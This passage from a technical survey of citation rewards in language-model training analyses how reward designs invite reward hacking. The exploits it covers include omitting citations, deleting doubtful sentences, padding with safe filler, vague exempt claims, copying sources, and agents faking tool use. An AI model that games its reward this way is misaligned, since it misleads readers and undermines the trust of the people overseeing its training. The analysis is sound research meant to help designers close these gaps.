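| 1,250, constant rate | −1.375 | 79.2% | 7.52 | 0.38 |
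| 1,479, constant rate | −1.408 | 79.7% | 7.72 | 0.41 |

At the best checkpoint, the model gave 287 real references, up from 168, in 160 answers, and did better on 30 of the 40 questions. Most of the gain came from the worst answers. The share of answers in which every reference was fake fell from 39 to 28 per cent.

Goyal reports a p-value below 0.0001 for the rise in reward. It reflects variation among sampled answers, so it can't show whether a second training run would give the same result. Goyal also chose the best checkpoint using the same 40 questions that measured the gain, which probably makes the gain look slightly larger than it is. A smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, peaked at the same point in training, which gives some support to the general pattern.

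Training also changed what the model cited. The share of references with a DOI, a publication's permanent identifier, dropped from 54 to 14 per cent. Goyal's explanation is that inventing a DOI is risky because it may belong to a different paper. Mentions of the *New England Journal of Medicine* rose from 68 to 89. On one question, about how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the untrained model had cited a study of that effect, while the trained model cited better-known papers about anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. The trained model still gave seven or eight references but chose safer ones, which helps only when the well-known paper, such as a landmark trial, is relevant to the question.

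### Did the floor remove the exploit?

An answer with no citations would have scored higher than the average answer at every checkpoint, although Goyal writes that the floor "removes the trivial exploit of citing nothing". An uncited answer scores −1. If a share v of an answer's references is real, the main term of its reward is v − 2(1 − v), or 3v − 2. That exceeds −1 only when v is greater than one third, and the penalty for uncited sentences can raise the threshold to about 37 per cent. The share of real references was 14.5 per cent before training and 23.3 per cent at its best.

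Untrained Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model, fabricated 68.5 per cent of its references on the same questions. That gives a main term of −1.06, which is still slightly worse than citing nothing.

Most individual answers would have scored lower than an uncited one too. Suppose an answer has seven references, each with an independent 14.5 per cent probability of being real. It needs at least three real ones to score above −1, which happens about 7 per cent of the time. If one of the four rollouts in a group had cited nothing, that rollout would have had the highest reward in roughly four out of five groups.

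A floor below −2.1, the lowest score a cited answer can get, would remove the exploit. But a model that knew no real paper on a subject would then score higher by making one up. With the floor at −1, it scores higher by leaving the references out, and most readers would probably prefer that to seven references, six of them fake. Goyal's floor gives a model this unreliable a reasonable incentive, though the opposite of the one Goyal describes.

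The explanations below for why the model kept citing are conjecture, because Goyal gives no count of answers without references. The rarity of such answers could be enough to explain it. The whole run sampled about 5,900 answers, and if the starting model left out its references once in 10,000 answers, the chance that every sampled answer had references is about 55 per cent.

There may also have been no gradual route to citing nothing. In the example with five claims, the score rises each time the model drops its weakest citation, but this requires that the model can identify the weakest one. If it can't distinguish its real references from its invented ones, its expected score is about −1.57 whether it gives one reference or seven. The score improves only when the model goes from one reference to none, so the reward did little to move it toward that point. Dropping a DOI or naming a famous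 journal was a small change to an ordinary answer, so these changes had many chances to occur during training and be reinforced.

Goyal checks for this kind of gaming by counting the references in answers with a positive reward. An answer with no references scores −1, so this check always excludes it. The group from before training may also be even smaller than three answers, since its average count is 2.5 and three whole numbers can't average 2.5. Goyal describes the group's 1.9 per cent share once as answers with rewards above zero and once as answers with rewards of zero or more, so perhaps only two answers were above zero.

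The floor also doesn't stop a model from giving only one safe citation. An answer of ten sentences with one real reference scores 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91. If every sentence had a reference, more than 97 per cent of them would have to be real to beat that. In a ten-sentence answer, all ten would have to be real, because nine real references and one fake score only 0.70. Llama 3.1 8B was too unreliable for this to matter much, but a model that could reliably give one real reference in each answer would soon learn to give only that one.

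### Withholding the reward unless the model searches

A model that cites from memory can only guess, so another approach is to make the citation reward depend on a search. In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) do this for agents that answer questions in several steps, using web search and other retrieval tools. They wanted to stop what they call tool-call hacking, in which an agent rewarded for a correct answer in the right format learns to call its tools as a formality, then reasons as if it had found something. When they replaced a search result with the single word "content", an agent trained with ordinary rewards continued as if it had found the information.

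In their system, every retrieved item has an identifier. After each tool call, the agent must state whether the result was helpful and list the identifiers it relies on, or write "null" if there are none. The step earns +1 if the tags are well formed, the helpfulness verdict matches the list, and every listed identifier exists. Otherwise it earns −1. The citation reward is the average over these steps.

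An agent that answers without calling a tool has no such steps, so its average is again zero divided by zero. Ma and colleagues set it to 0, the midpoint of a reward that runs from −1 to +1. On this term alone, answering from memory scores higher than searching if the agent gets more than half of its steps wrong.

The rest of the reward makes skipping the search more expensive. One term has a judge model score, from 0 to 1, how well the cited evidence supports the final answer, and an agent that made no tool call gets 0 for it. As the agent's answers improve during training, this term gradually gives way to a score for correctness. A third term swaps the evidence and checks whether the agent's verdict changes. If the cited passages become irrelevant, its confidence that they helped should fall. If a plausible passage replaces a result it had dismissed, its confidence should rise. (With no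 steps to test, the formula for this term divides by zero too, and zero seems the natural reading.)

The final reward is the average of the three parts. A correct answer without a search can therefore earn at most one third. A correct answer that follows the citation rules and has full support earns at least two thirds, as long as the agent's verdicts don't move the wrong way when the evidence changes.

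The gate requires a search but not a citation. A step marked unhelpful with a null citation gets the full +1, which is reasonable because an agent that finds nothing useful should say so and try another tool. But an agent could also search once, dismiss the results, and answer from memory. The judge should then give a low score because it has no cited evidence to compare with the answer, although that score has little weight late in training. If the answer is correct, the agent could get a reward close to two thirds without citing anything, about twice what it would get for skipping the search.

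The published results don't show whether any agent learned to do this. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and tested it on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. A judge model marked 67.2 per cent of its answers correct, compared with 61.7 per cent for an agent with the same tools but only format and correctness rewards. When the researchers removed the term for supported answers, training became unstable and often collapsed. They didn't test the gate separately. Before applying the reward, they had trained the model on examples written by GPT-5, keeping only those with three to ten steps. A model first trained on such examples rarely answers without searching, so the gate probably had little effect.

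## Citation recall over the sentences the model wrote

A model rewarded only for citation precision can remove the citation from a doubtful sentence without lowering its reward. Citation recall penalizes this because it divides by the number of sentences and counts an uncited sentence as a failure. Many designers therefore reward recall and precision together, often as the citation F1. But recall covers only the sentences the model wrote, so the model can also avoid the penalty by deleting the doubtful sentence.

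### Dropping the citation or dropping the sentence

Suppose an answer has *n* sentences, *k* of them carry one citation each, and the support judge accepts *S* of those citations. Precision is S/k and recall is S/n, so the F1 simplifies to

F1 = 2S ÷ (k + n)

The table gives the expected scores for the five claims used earlier, whose citations pass with probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4.

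| Claims cited | Recall, other sentences kept | F1, other sentences kept | F1, other sentences deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.190 | 0.317 | 0.950 |
| 2 | 0.370 | 0.529 | 0.925 |
| 3 | 0.530 | 0.663 | 0.883 |
| 4 | 0.650 | 0.722 | 0.813 |
| 5 | 0.730 | 0.730 | 0.730 |

If all five sentences stay in the answer, the model does best by citing all five. Adding a citation to an existing sentence raises the expected F1 whenever the citation's probability of passing is more than half the current F1. With four citations the F1 is 0.722, so the fifth citation's probability of 0.4 is above the required 0.361.

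The last column matches the precision column from the earlier example. When every sentence has one citation, *k* equals *n*, so precision, recall and F1 are all equal, and the best answer is again a single sentence the model is sure of. Adding a new sentence with its own citation raises F1 only if the citation's probability of being correct is higher than the current F1, which is twice the threshold for adding a citation to an existing sentence.

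Removing the weakest citation from the full answer lowers the F1 from 0.730 to 0.722, while deleting the whole sentence raises it to 0.813. Deleting the sentence therefore scores higher, even though it is worse for the reader.

The third sentence of the bridge answer, about the flood, had no citation, and the answer's F1 was 0.77. Deleting that sentence raises the F1 to 0.89 but lowers answer coverage from 0.60 to 0.40. Citing a good source for it instead would raise the F1 to 0.91, while citing a bad one would lower it to 0.71. The model should therefore keep the sentence and look for a source only if it is about 90 per cent sure of finding a good one.

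Safe filler also raises the score. If the model adds to the five-claim answer an obvious sentence with a 99 per cent chance of passing, the F1 rises from 0.730 to 0.773. A model can therefore replace required facts with statements that are easier to source, without writing less.

### Rewarding support and nothing else

The most direct evidence of deletion comes from a reward that doesn't involve citations. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained two models with GRPO on 4,000 prompts, half of which came with documents. An answer earned 1 if a judge model found no unsupported or contradictory sentence in it, and 0 otherwise. The judge checked sentences against the document if there was one and against general knowledge if there wasn't. Like citation recall, this reward depends only on the sentences the model wrote.

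| | Qwen3-4B, before | Qwen3-4B, after | DeepSeek 8B, before | DeepSeek 8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with no unsupported sentence | 21.4% | 41.2% | 20.6% | 51.2% |
| Coverage of the points each question required | 0.459 | 0.334 | 0.364 | 0.163 |
| Claims per answer | 16.0 | 11.7 | 19.4 | 8.6 |

Coverage fell almost exactly in proportion to the number of claims. Qwen lost 27 per cent of both, and the DeepSeek model lost 55 per cent of its coverage and 56 per cent of its claims. If the models had mostly cut padding, coverage would have fallen less.

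In early runs, the DeepSeek model's answers became much shorter within a few training steps. The training setup gives a fixed penalty to any answer too short to judge, but this only rules out the most extreme cases. The shortening also spread to tasks that weren't meant to test support, such as creative writing, where Qwen's win rate against a fixed opponent fell from 20.8 to 10.8 per cent.

This reward penalizes long answers much more than citation recall does, because one bad sentence cancels the credit for all the others. If the verdicts are independent, the five claims together would earn 0.16 on average, and the most certain one alone would earn 0.95. Under F1, the two options would earn 0.73 and 0.95. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the direction of the effect, but a reward based on citation recall would probably cause a smaller loss.

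Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding quantity. Adapting the reward of Chen and colleagues, they added 0.1 times the logarithm of one plus the number of supported sentences, and another 0.1 if a judge preferred the answer to one from the untrained model. Qwen then made 19.9 claims per answer, more than before training, but its coverage of 0.418 was still lower than before training. The DeepSeek model barely changed, with 8.9 claims per answer and a coverage of 0.223.

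The bonus for quantity is small compared with the risk that an added sentence fails. If an answer has four sentences that are certain to pass, the bonus justifies adding a fifth only if that sentence has more than a 98 per cent chance of passing. A larger bonus would still reward a sentence about the bridge's piers as much as one about its opening.

### Points for sentences, citations and required facts

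Huang and colleagues had already trained Llama 2 7B in 2024 with a reward that also pays for required facts. It adds or subtracts 0.2 in three places:

- for each required fact, depending on whether the answer contains it;
- for each sentence, depending on whether its cited passages support it;
- for each citation, depending on whether it is relevant under ALCE's rule.

Because this reward is a sum, each sentence contributes to it separately. A sentence with one citation adds 0.4 if the citation passes and subtracts 0.4 if it fails, which averages 0.8p − 0.4 when the probability of passing is p. The table compares the model's three options, counting deletion as zero.

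| What the model does | Ordinary sentence | Sentence with a required fact |
|---|---|---|
| States it with one citation | 0.8p − 0.4 | 0.8p |
| States it without a citation | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Deletes it | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary sentence is worth citing if p is above one half and worth deleting if p is below. Leaving it uncited is never the best choice. Stating a required fact adds 0.4, because it turns a loss of 0.2 into a gain of 0.2. A cited sentence containing a required fact is therefore worth including at any p above zero, but when p is below 0.25, the model does better still by stating the fact without a citation.

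In practice, a model can only guess which facts are on the list. If a claim has a probability *r* of being on it, citing the claim is better than deleting it when p is above (1 − r)/2. For a claim with a 50% chance of being on the list, p only has to be above 0.25. The reward for required facts therefore gives the model more reason to keep a doubtful claim the more that claim looks like an answer to the question.

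For QAMPARI, the reward follows ALCE's rule of giving full marks for five items, so each correct item after the fifth adds 0.2 instead of 0.4.

This reward still has two weaknesses. An obvious sentence with a p of 0.95 adds 0.36, almost as much as a required fact does. The search that produced the training examples stopped after five sentences for ASQA and ELI5, which limited padding but also meant that padding could take the place of a required fact.

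The other weakness is that, for a sentence the model will keep anyway, adding a citation raises the expected reward whenever p is above 0.25. The reward can therefore favour a citation that will probably fail over no citation. Huang and colleagues inspected 30 answers from their final model and found that irrelevant citations made up about 32 per cent of the citation errors. One answer about quantum mechanics said that particles can have spin-up and spin-down states and cited two passages that don't mention them. The model apparently knew about these states from its original training.

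### How Huang and colleagues trained the model

After the model learned to imitate ChatGPT's cited answers, the researchers applied rejection sampling one sentence at a time. At each step, the program sampled two continuations of each of eight partial answers and kept the eight results with the highest total reward.

Training then used PPO, with each part of the reward assigned to a specific token. The score for a sentence went to its last token, the score for a citation to its closing bracket, and the score for required facts to the end of the answer. A deleted sentence has no token to penalize, so only the required-facts score can penalize what the answer is missing.

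The two stages together improved all three measures on ASQA. Coverage rose from 35.6 to 40.1 per cent, citation recall from 74.8 to 77.8 and precision from 68.0 to 76.3. On ELI5, citation recall rose much more, from 49.7 to 60.9 per cent, but coverage fell slightly on both ELI5, from 12.0 to 11.5, and QAMPARI, from 17.3 to 16.7. In the runs that used PPO without rejection sampling, both citation scores rose steadily while coverage fluctuated.

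### Removing one part of the reward

To see what each part of the reward did, Huang and colleagues trained a separate model for each dataset, using only rejection sampling. They then repeated the training with only the reward for required facts, and again with only the two citation rewards.

| | Starting model | All rewards | Required facts only | Citations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA: coverage | 34.84 | 40.24 | 41.29 | 39.79 |
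| ASQA: citation recall | 69.30 | 77.65 | 49.51 | 79.42 |
| ASQA: tokens per answer | not given | 51.34 | 56.34 | 55.89 |
| QAMPARI: coverage | 17.66 | 17.48 | 23.12 | 12.62 |
| QAMPARI: citation recall | 16.14 | 20.62 | 15.99 | 20.31 |
| QAMPARI: tokens per answer | not given | 11.24 | 15.29 | 10.91 |
| ELI5: coverage | 12.77 | 11.87 | 13.60 | 11.17 |
| ELI5: citation recall | 49.37 | 61.27 | 41.06 | 62.92 |
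| ELI5: tokens per answer | not given | 83.01 | 88.38 | 84.26 |

The loss of coverage on QAMPARI is the clearest result. The lists stayed nearly the same length, but the share of listed items that were correct also fell, from 20.7 to 17.6 per cent. The model had replaced correct items with incorrect ones, so a designer who tracked only answer length would have missed the loss.

Only about one QAMPARI item in five had a citation that supported it. At that rate, the citation rewards alone give an average item −0.24 points, so the model should have listed very little. One likely reason it didn't is that the prompt told it to write at least five answers for questions that have more than five. Rejection sampling may also have kept the lists longer, because the model imitates the best lists it sampled, and unusually many items in those lists will have had supporting citations.

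The much smaller losses on ASQA and ELI5 could be due to chance, since each dataset has only about a thousand test questions.

With the citation rewards alone, coverage rose by five points over the starting model on ASQA, but fell by five on QAMPARI and by 1.6 on ELI5. This is probably because the retrieved passages contained 58 per cent of the required facts on ASQA, but only 21 per cent on QAMPARI and 9 per cent on ELI5. A reward for staying close to the passages brings in required facts when the passages contain them. When they don't, the model has to choose between stating a fact from memory and writing a sentence it can source.

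On QAMPARI, the full reward left coverage almost unchanged, while the reward for required facts alone raised it to 23.1. Weighting the rewards equally was enough to offset the coverage lost to the citation rewards, but not to increase coverage overall.

The ablation can't show what citation recall does by itself, because the researchers always removed recall and precision together. They also didn't repeat the ablation with PPO, which also learns from bad answers and might have led the model to the shorter lists.

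### Fewer sentences on unfamiliar questions

Huang and colleagues also took the models trained on all three datasets and tested them on *ExpertQA*, a set of questions from specialised fields that they hadn't used in training. After both stages, the share of supported sentences had risen from 51.33 to 66.12 per cent, while the number of sentences across 2,169 answers had fallen from 7,293 to 6,256.

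Multiplying these figures gives a rough count of each kind of sentence. Supported sentences rose from about 3,740 to 4,140, and unsupported ones fell from about 3,550 to 2,120. Most of the improvement therefore came from the drop in unsupported sentences. This is consistent with deletion, though the model may have rewritten some of these sentences or given them a better source.

The deletions, if that is what they were, did little measurable harm. Coverage was 15.28 per cent before training and 15.23 per cent afterwards, although it is measured against a list of only three claims per question, which would miss many losses. The share of factually correct claims also barely changed, from 83.5 to 83.8 per cent. If the model had mainly removed false statements, that share should have risen more.

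The shorter answers appeared in only one of the six training variants. The model wrote 7,450 sentences after rejection sampling alone and 7,322 after PPO alone, both slightly more than the starting model. The three variants that gave each answer a single overall reward wrote about 8,000 or more. The *ExpertQA* prompt also invited the model to say "I don't know" and explain why, and Huang and colleagues don't report how often each version did so. The fall in sentence count is consistent with the deletion incentive but is weak evidence for it.

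### Citation F1 in later systems

Later work has used citation F1 to guide a search, to filter training examples and to reward a model directly. The incentive to delete sentences differs in each case.

In Think&Cite, Li and Ng use citation F1 to guide a model as it writes an answer, without training the model. Their system builds a tree of possible answers. Each branch adds a sentence with its own web-style search query and citations to passages from a fixed collection. The system scores a partial answer by adding its citation F1 to a measure of text quality from a model trained on human preferences, then explores the more promising branches further. The score has no term for whether the answer includes required facts.

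A single supported sentence already has an F1 of 1, which no continuation can improve, so the citation score alone should make the search favour short answers. Yet removing the citation score lowered GPT-4o's coverage on ASQA from 50.1 to 46.7 per cent and its citation recall from 89.5 to 81.3 per cent.

One plausible explanation is that the score steers the search toward passages that contain the answer, as the citation rewards seem to have done for Huang and colleagues on the same dataset. The model also determines when the answer is finished, and since its weights never change, it can't learn to stop earlier. Li and Ng report token counts for everything the system generates during the search, but not the length of the final answers.

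Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A3*, had GPT-4 write questions and cited answers from Wikipedia passages, then kept only the examples with an F1 of at least 0.9, which reduced the set from 31,823 to 13,225. After being fine-tuned on these and then trained to prefer correct citations, Llama 3.1 8B had a citation recall of 82.7 per cent on ASQA, compared with 73.0 for GPT-4. But it covered only 32.5 per cent of the required facts, while GPT-4 covered 41.3.

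The researchers attribute the gap in coverage to the model's size. Training didn't cause the gap, since the untrained model covered only 27.2 per cent. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama 2 7B model of Huang and colleagues reached 40.1 per cent. That model trained on ASQA questions and earned points for required facts, whereas the filter in A3 checks only whether the citations support what the answer contains.

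In *FineRef*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) include correctness in the reward. They train a model to write an answer, label each citation as correct, mismatched or irrelevant to the question, and then write a corrected answer. The first attempt earns +1 if its citation F1 is at least 0.7 and its correctness score is at least 0.4, and −1 otherwise. The thresholds for the corrected answer are slightly higher.

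Once an attempt meets the correctness threshold, covering more facts adds nothing to its reward. If correctness is the share of required facts included and a question has five, an attempt with two facts and clean citations earns as much as one with all five. A second reward reduces this problem by comparing the correction with the attempt. It adds 1 if the correction's F1 and correctness are both at least as high as the attempt's, and subtracts 1 if either is lower. A correction that fixes the citations but deletes a required fact therefore scores two points lower than one that keeps it.

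On ASQA, a 7-billion-parameter model's corrected answers covered 43.1 per cent of the required facts, up from 38.6 in its first attempts, and citation F1 rose from 77.4 to 84.7. In a separate ablation, training without the reward that compares the first and corrected answers lowered coverage from 43.4 to 42.0 and F1 from 85.2 to 81.6.

Removing the label for irrelevant citations affected coverage more, lowering it to 39.9 per cent. A citation gets this label when it supports its sentence but the sentence doesn't help to answer the question. The label therefore targets the safe filler that an F1 score rewards. Peng and colleagues don't report answer length or test removing the correctness thresholds alone, so the results don't show how much those thresholds protect coverage.

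The F1 is also still part of the reward for agents that write long research reports. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), 60 per cent of the citation reward comes from the average F1 and 40 per cent from the format of the citations. *DR Tulu* (2025) computes its F1 over claims extracted from the model's own answer. When a claim has no citation, however, a judge model decides whether it needs one.

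## Exempting claims that need no citation

ALCE's citation recall gives zero to every uncited sentence, even one like "In summary, both designs have drawbacks." A model trained on that score learns to delete such sentences or attach needless citations to them. Gao and colleagues could ignore the problem because the answers they tested rarely contained such sentences. In *LongCite*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) had models answer questions about long documents and found that most responses contained several "functional sentences", which introduce a list or sum up what came before. They therefore had a judge model exempt these sentences from citation.

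It is difficult to decide which sentences to excuse. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) had human annotators treat every statement about the external world as needing a citation, even a trivially true one, because readers differ in what they already know. Its guidelines excuse sentences about "I" and statements inside a hypothetical scenario. Zhang and colleagues excuse more. Their judge, GPT-4o, reads the uncited statement along with the question and the whole answer. It gives the statement full marks for recall if the statement opens the answer, makes a transition, or summarizes or reasons from what the answer has already said.

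*On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* excludes a statement from the recall average, without a separate judgement, if it has no citation and the passages together don't support it. This exempts greetings and transitions, but also made-up facts. A model therefore loses recall for leaving a well-supported fact uncited, but not for inventing a fact and leaving it uncited.

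A prompt in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), an audit of AI-written research reports, has separate classes for uncited sentences that a nearby citation covers, for recaps, and for sentences that need no source. A specific claim, such as a percentage of GDP, goes into the "unknown source" class unless a nearby citation clearly covers it.

Exempting claims that need no citation is sensible when reading a report, but as a training reward it would penalize a model for being specific. A model needs a source for "The bridge reopened in 1974" but may not need one for "The bridge has had an eventful history" if the judge reads that sentence as an introduction. The model can therefore avoid the need for a citation by saying less.

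### How DR Tulu scores citations

DR Tulu-8B is an open model that searches the web and scientific papers and then writes a long report with citations. Its developers, mainly at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, started from Qwen3-8B. They first trained it to imitate searches and answers by stronger models, and then used GRPO. The main reward scores each answer against a rubric, a list of points that a good answer to that question must contain. *DR Tulu* describes the citation reward as one of three auxiliary rewards, and computes it as follows:

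1. The scoring program extracts the claims from the answer, with the identifiers of the search results that each one cites.
2. For a cited claim, a judge model rates the support from all its cited text together, and recall is 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. For an uncited claim, the judge decides whether it needs a citation. Recall is 0 if it does and 1 if it doesn't.
3. Precision is 1 if the cited text is relevant to the claim and 0 if it isn't. An uncited claim always gets 1.
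4. Each claim gets an F1 from its own recall and precision, and the program averages these over all the claims.
5. The program computes the share of cited identifiers that match a real search result. With no citations, this share is 0.
6. The reward is 0.6 times the average F1 plus 0.4 times that share.

| Claim | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited, fully supported | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cited, partially supported | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
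| Cited, relevant text but no support | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cited, irrelevant text | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncited, needs a citation | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Uncited, exempt | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Precision has almost no effect in this formula. Text that supports a claim is also relevant to it, so whenever recall is above zero, a consistent judge will give a precision of 1. When recall is zero, F1 is zero whatever the precision. The precision term's only effect is therefore to raise a partially supported claim's score from 0.5 to 0.67. Adding an irrelevant citation to a good one probably doesn't lower the score either, because the judge receives the cited texts joined together.

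In practice, this is a recall score over the claims the model wrote, plus a bonus for using real identifiers. An exempt claim scores the same as a fully supported one.

### Four answers compared

| Answer | Average F1 | Valid identifiers | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No citations, every claim needs one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No citations, every claim exempt | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Exempt claims plus one claim with a valid, supporting citation | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
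| Ten claims that need sources, all cited with valid identifiers, eight fully supported and two unsupported | 0.8 | 1 | 0.88 |

The second answer is a minor problem, because an answer that cites all its claims with valid identifiers scores above 0.60 once more than a third of those claims have full support. The third answer is more serious, because a page of generalities with one safe citation gets full marks and beats a specific, mostly well-sourced answer. DR Tulu's separate format reward doesn't prevent this, because it gives 0.3 points for including at least one citation and nothing for any more.

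If each of the four sentences in the first section's bridge answer counts as one claim, three have full support and the uncited sentence about the flood scores zero, so the reward is 0.85. Replacing that sentence with the one about an eventful history raises the reward to 1.00 if the judge exempts the new sentence, but the reader no longer learns about the 1974 reopening.

Deleting the flood sentence would also give 1.00. But if the answer has other unsupported claims, replacing a claim with a vague, exempt sentence earns a higher reward than deleting it. The fourth answer in the table has two unsupported claims. Deleting one of them leaves eight good claims out of nine and a reward of 0.933, while replacing it with an exempt sentence gives nine out of ten and 0.940. The model could also raise the reward to 0.94 by keeping both unsupported claims and adding ten exempt sentences.

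A designer could remove this advantage by leaving exempt claims out of the average. Padding would then have no effect on the score, and replacing a claim with a vague, exempt one would earn no more than deleting it. The designer would still have to decide how to score an answer made only of exempt claims. Zhang and colleagues limit exempt text in their training data by discarding any answer in which fewer than 20 per cent of the statements have citations.

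In DR Tulu's training, the rubric reward has to make specific answers worthwhile, which it can do only if the rubrics require specifics. A vague sentence may satisfy "The response should discuss benchmarks", but not a rubric that names the benchmarks. The researchers had a model with web search classify their rubrics. It found that 22 per cent of those a model had written from memory stated a specific fact, compared with 56 per cent of those written after a search. DR Tulu uses rubrics written after a search, so vague answers earn less reward, although a large minority of its rubrics still name only a topic.

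### What training did to the citations

On ScholarQA-CS2, training with all the rewards improved both citation scores substantially.

| | After imitation only | After GRPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation precision | 65.3 | 90.5 | +25.2 |
| Citation recall | 51.6 | 71.6 | +20.0 |
| Rubric score | 81.4 | 92.4 | +11.0 |
| Answer precision | 91.0 | 98.8 | +7.8 |

The model doesn't seem to have become vague. Its rubric score rose, and its depth score on DeepResearch Bench went from 35.3 to 44.5. It averaged 35.8 citations per answer on ScholarQA-CS2, so it wasn't giving just one safe citation. The benchmark's judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the judge during training was GPT-4.1-mini, so the gains aren't limited to the judge used in training.

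The table doesn't show how much of this came from the citation reward, because the rubric, search and format rewards were also active. To test the citation reward, the researchers split a run at step 650 and continued one branch with it and one without it to step 1,300, using otherwise the same settings.

| | HealthBench | ResearchQA | ScholarQA-CS2 | DeepResearch Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
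| Citation reward on | 42.7 | 71.0 | 86.4 | 42.1 | 60.6 |
| Citation reward off | 44.7 | 71.9 | 86.7 | 41.4 | 61.2 |

The researchers conclude that the rubric reward, rather than the citation reward, drives the gains. That may well be right for content, but the test is weaker for citations because both branches had already trained with the citation reward for 650 steps. Training with it for 650 more steps didn't raise the overall scores, but a run without it from the beginning might have turned out differently.

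The comparison also doesn't report citation precision and recall separately. The ScholarQA-CS2 score is the average of the four measures in the previous table, so a rise in content quality could hide a drop in citation quality. The two citation measures contributed 11.3 of the 16.0 points that the average gained between imitation and the final model.

In the main run, the researchers also switched off the citation reward after step 650. They say it had converged and no longer improved performance, and its many calls to the judge slowed training dramatically. Each step scored 256 answers, eight for each of 32 questions. If each answer has thirty cited claims, and each claim needs two judgements made in separate calls, that is about 15,000 calls per step.

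They later had to switch the citation reward back on because citation performance dropped, and it stayed on from step 3,350 to the end of training at step 4,000. *DR Tulu* doesn't report how large the drop was or what caused it. But a rubric about content gives a model little reason to keep its citations, and the format reward requires only one, so one would expect some decline over 2,700 steps without the citation reward. The drop is evidence that the reward mattered, and it is stronger than the split run's evidence that it didn't.

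### Copying the source

A model can avoid unsupported claims by being vague or by copying the retrieved text word for word. A copied claim with the right identifier gets full marks for recall and precision, however specific it is, as in Gao and colleagues' test with copied sentences. *DR Tulu* gives copying to maximize citation precision as an example of reward hacking that its negative rubrics can identify and suppress.

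A negative rubric describes a fault and subtracts from the score of any answer that has it. Because nobody can list every fault in advance, the rubrics change during training. At each step, GPT-4.1 compares the eight rollouts for a question and writes new rubrics for merits or faults that the existing ones miss. A judge then scores each rollout on each rubric. The program removes any added rubric on which all the rollouts score the same. It keeps at most five of the others per question, choosing those whose scores vary most.

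This should work well against copying when some rollouts copy and others don't. If all eight copy, GPT-4.1 has no contrast to draw on, and its instructions exclude criteria that apply equally to every response. Even if it did write a rubric against copying, all eight would score the same and the program would remove the rubric. The method therefore has to catch copying before all the rollouts do it.

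The researchers don't report how often DR Tulu copied, or whether negative rubrics reduced copying. They demonstrated negative rubrics on a different fault. When they trained Qwen3-8B repeatedly on one request, for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation, some rollouts unexpectedly contained Python code. With evolving rubrics, negative rubrics against irrelevant code were added and the code became less common. A fixed rubric that asked only for a mention of the first paper on the subject had no such effect. Code in a survey is much easier to spot than copying, which GPT-4.1 can detect only by comparing the answer with the search results. *DR Tulu* says that GPT-4.1 normally receives these results, but in one experiment with Qwen3-8B as judge and rubric writer, the researchers gave it only the final answers to save space.

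### Can a judge tell which claims need a citation?

The exemption depends on the judge correctly deciding which claims need a source. Suppose a claim's citation has probability *p* of fully supporting it, and the judge would exempt the same claim with probability *w* if it had no citation. In an answer that already has other valid citations, the model gets a higher expected reward by citing the claim only if *p* is greater than *w*. A judge that wrongly exempts one in five claims that need a source therefore gives the model a reason to leave its weakest claims uncited. If the judge instead requires a source for a plain transition, it encourages the model to delete the transition.

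There are few direct measurements of how well models judge whether a statement needs a citation. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4o with human annotators on 1,064 statements, and the two agreed on citation recall for 75.0 per cent of them, with a kappa of 0.544. These figures also cover judgements about whether a citation supports a statement, so they don't separately measure how well GPT-4o judges whether an uncited statement needs one.

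Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, come closer. They showed people pairs of Wikipedia sentences, asked which should have a citation, and gave eleven language models the same choices. The best model, DeepSeek, agreed with the human choice 62.7 per cent of the time and GPT-5 61.2 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Only one person judged each pair, however, so nobody knows how often two people would have agreed. Choosing between two sentences is also a different task from deciding whether one claim needs a source, and a model could be better at the second.

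The pattern of disagreement between people and models is more worrying than its size. People chose sentences containing numbers 61.9 per cent of the time. Every model chose them less often, with GPT-5 close behind at 61.6 per cent and Mistral Small at only 48.0 per cent. Sentences with people's names showed a similar gap. If a judge with this bias also exempts such claims more readily, the exemption would let through unsourced exact figures and facts about named people, as well as vague text.

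The models were also more likely than people to choose sentences that Wikipedia editors had marked "citation needed". Llama 70B chose them 74.8 per cent of the time, compared with 58.7 per cent for people. Ando and Harada attribute this to the models' training data, which probably contains many sentences with that label.

In *Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Citation Needed Detection on Wikipedia for Lower-Resource Languages*, Quaremba, Rechkemmer and colleagues (2026) test how well models decide whether a sentence needs a citation, using Wikipedia's featured articles in 18 languages. They label a sentence as needing a citation if it has one or if its paragraph ends with one. Small models fine-tuned on these labels clearly outperformed prompted GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. DR Tulu's judge is also prompted, so a small trained classifier might make this decision better and with less compute.

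However, the labels record what editors did, and editors' practices differ. According to the labels, fewer than 2 per cent of the English sentences needed no citation, compared with 38 per cent of the Dutch ones. Some of a prompted model's errors may therefore reflect a reasonable standard that the editors of the Wikipedia being tested don't share. A classifier trained on Wikipedia would also learn conventions that suit an encyclopedia better than a research report. A sentence describing the plot of *Avatar* needs no citation in an article about the film, because the film is the obvious source, but it might need one in a report on science fiction.

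## Counting coverage against required facts

Citation recall divides by the number of sentences the model wrote, so deleting a doubtful sentence always removes a possible failure, even if the metric exempts some sentences. A designer can fix this by listing the required facts before the model answers and dividing by the number of facts on the list. Leaving out a fact then lowers the score because the fact still counts in the denominator.

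### Dividing by a fixed list

The simplest score is the number of required facts that the answer states with good support, divided by the number on the list. To discourage wild guesses as well, the designer can use an F1:

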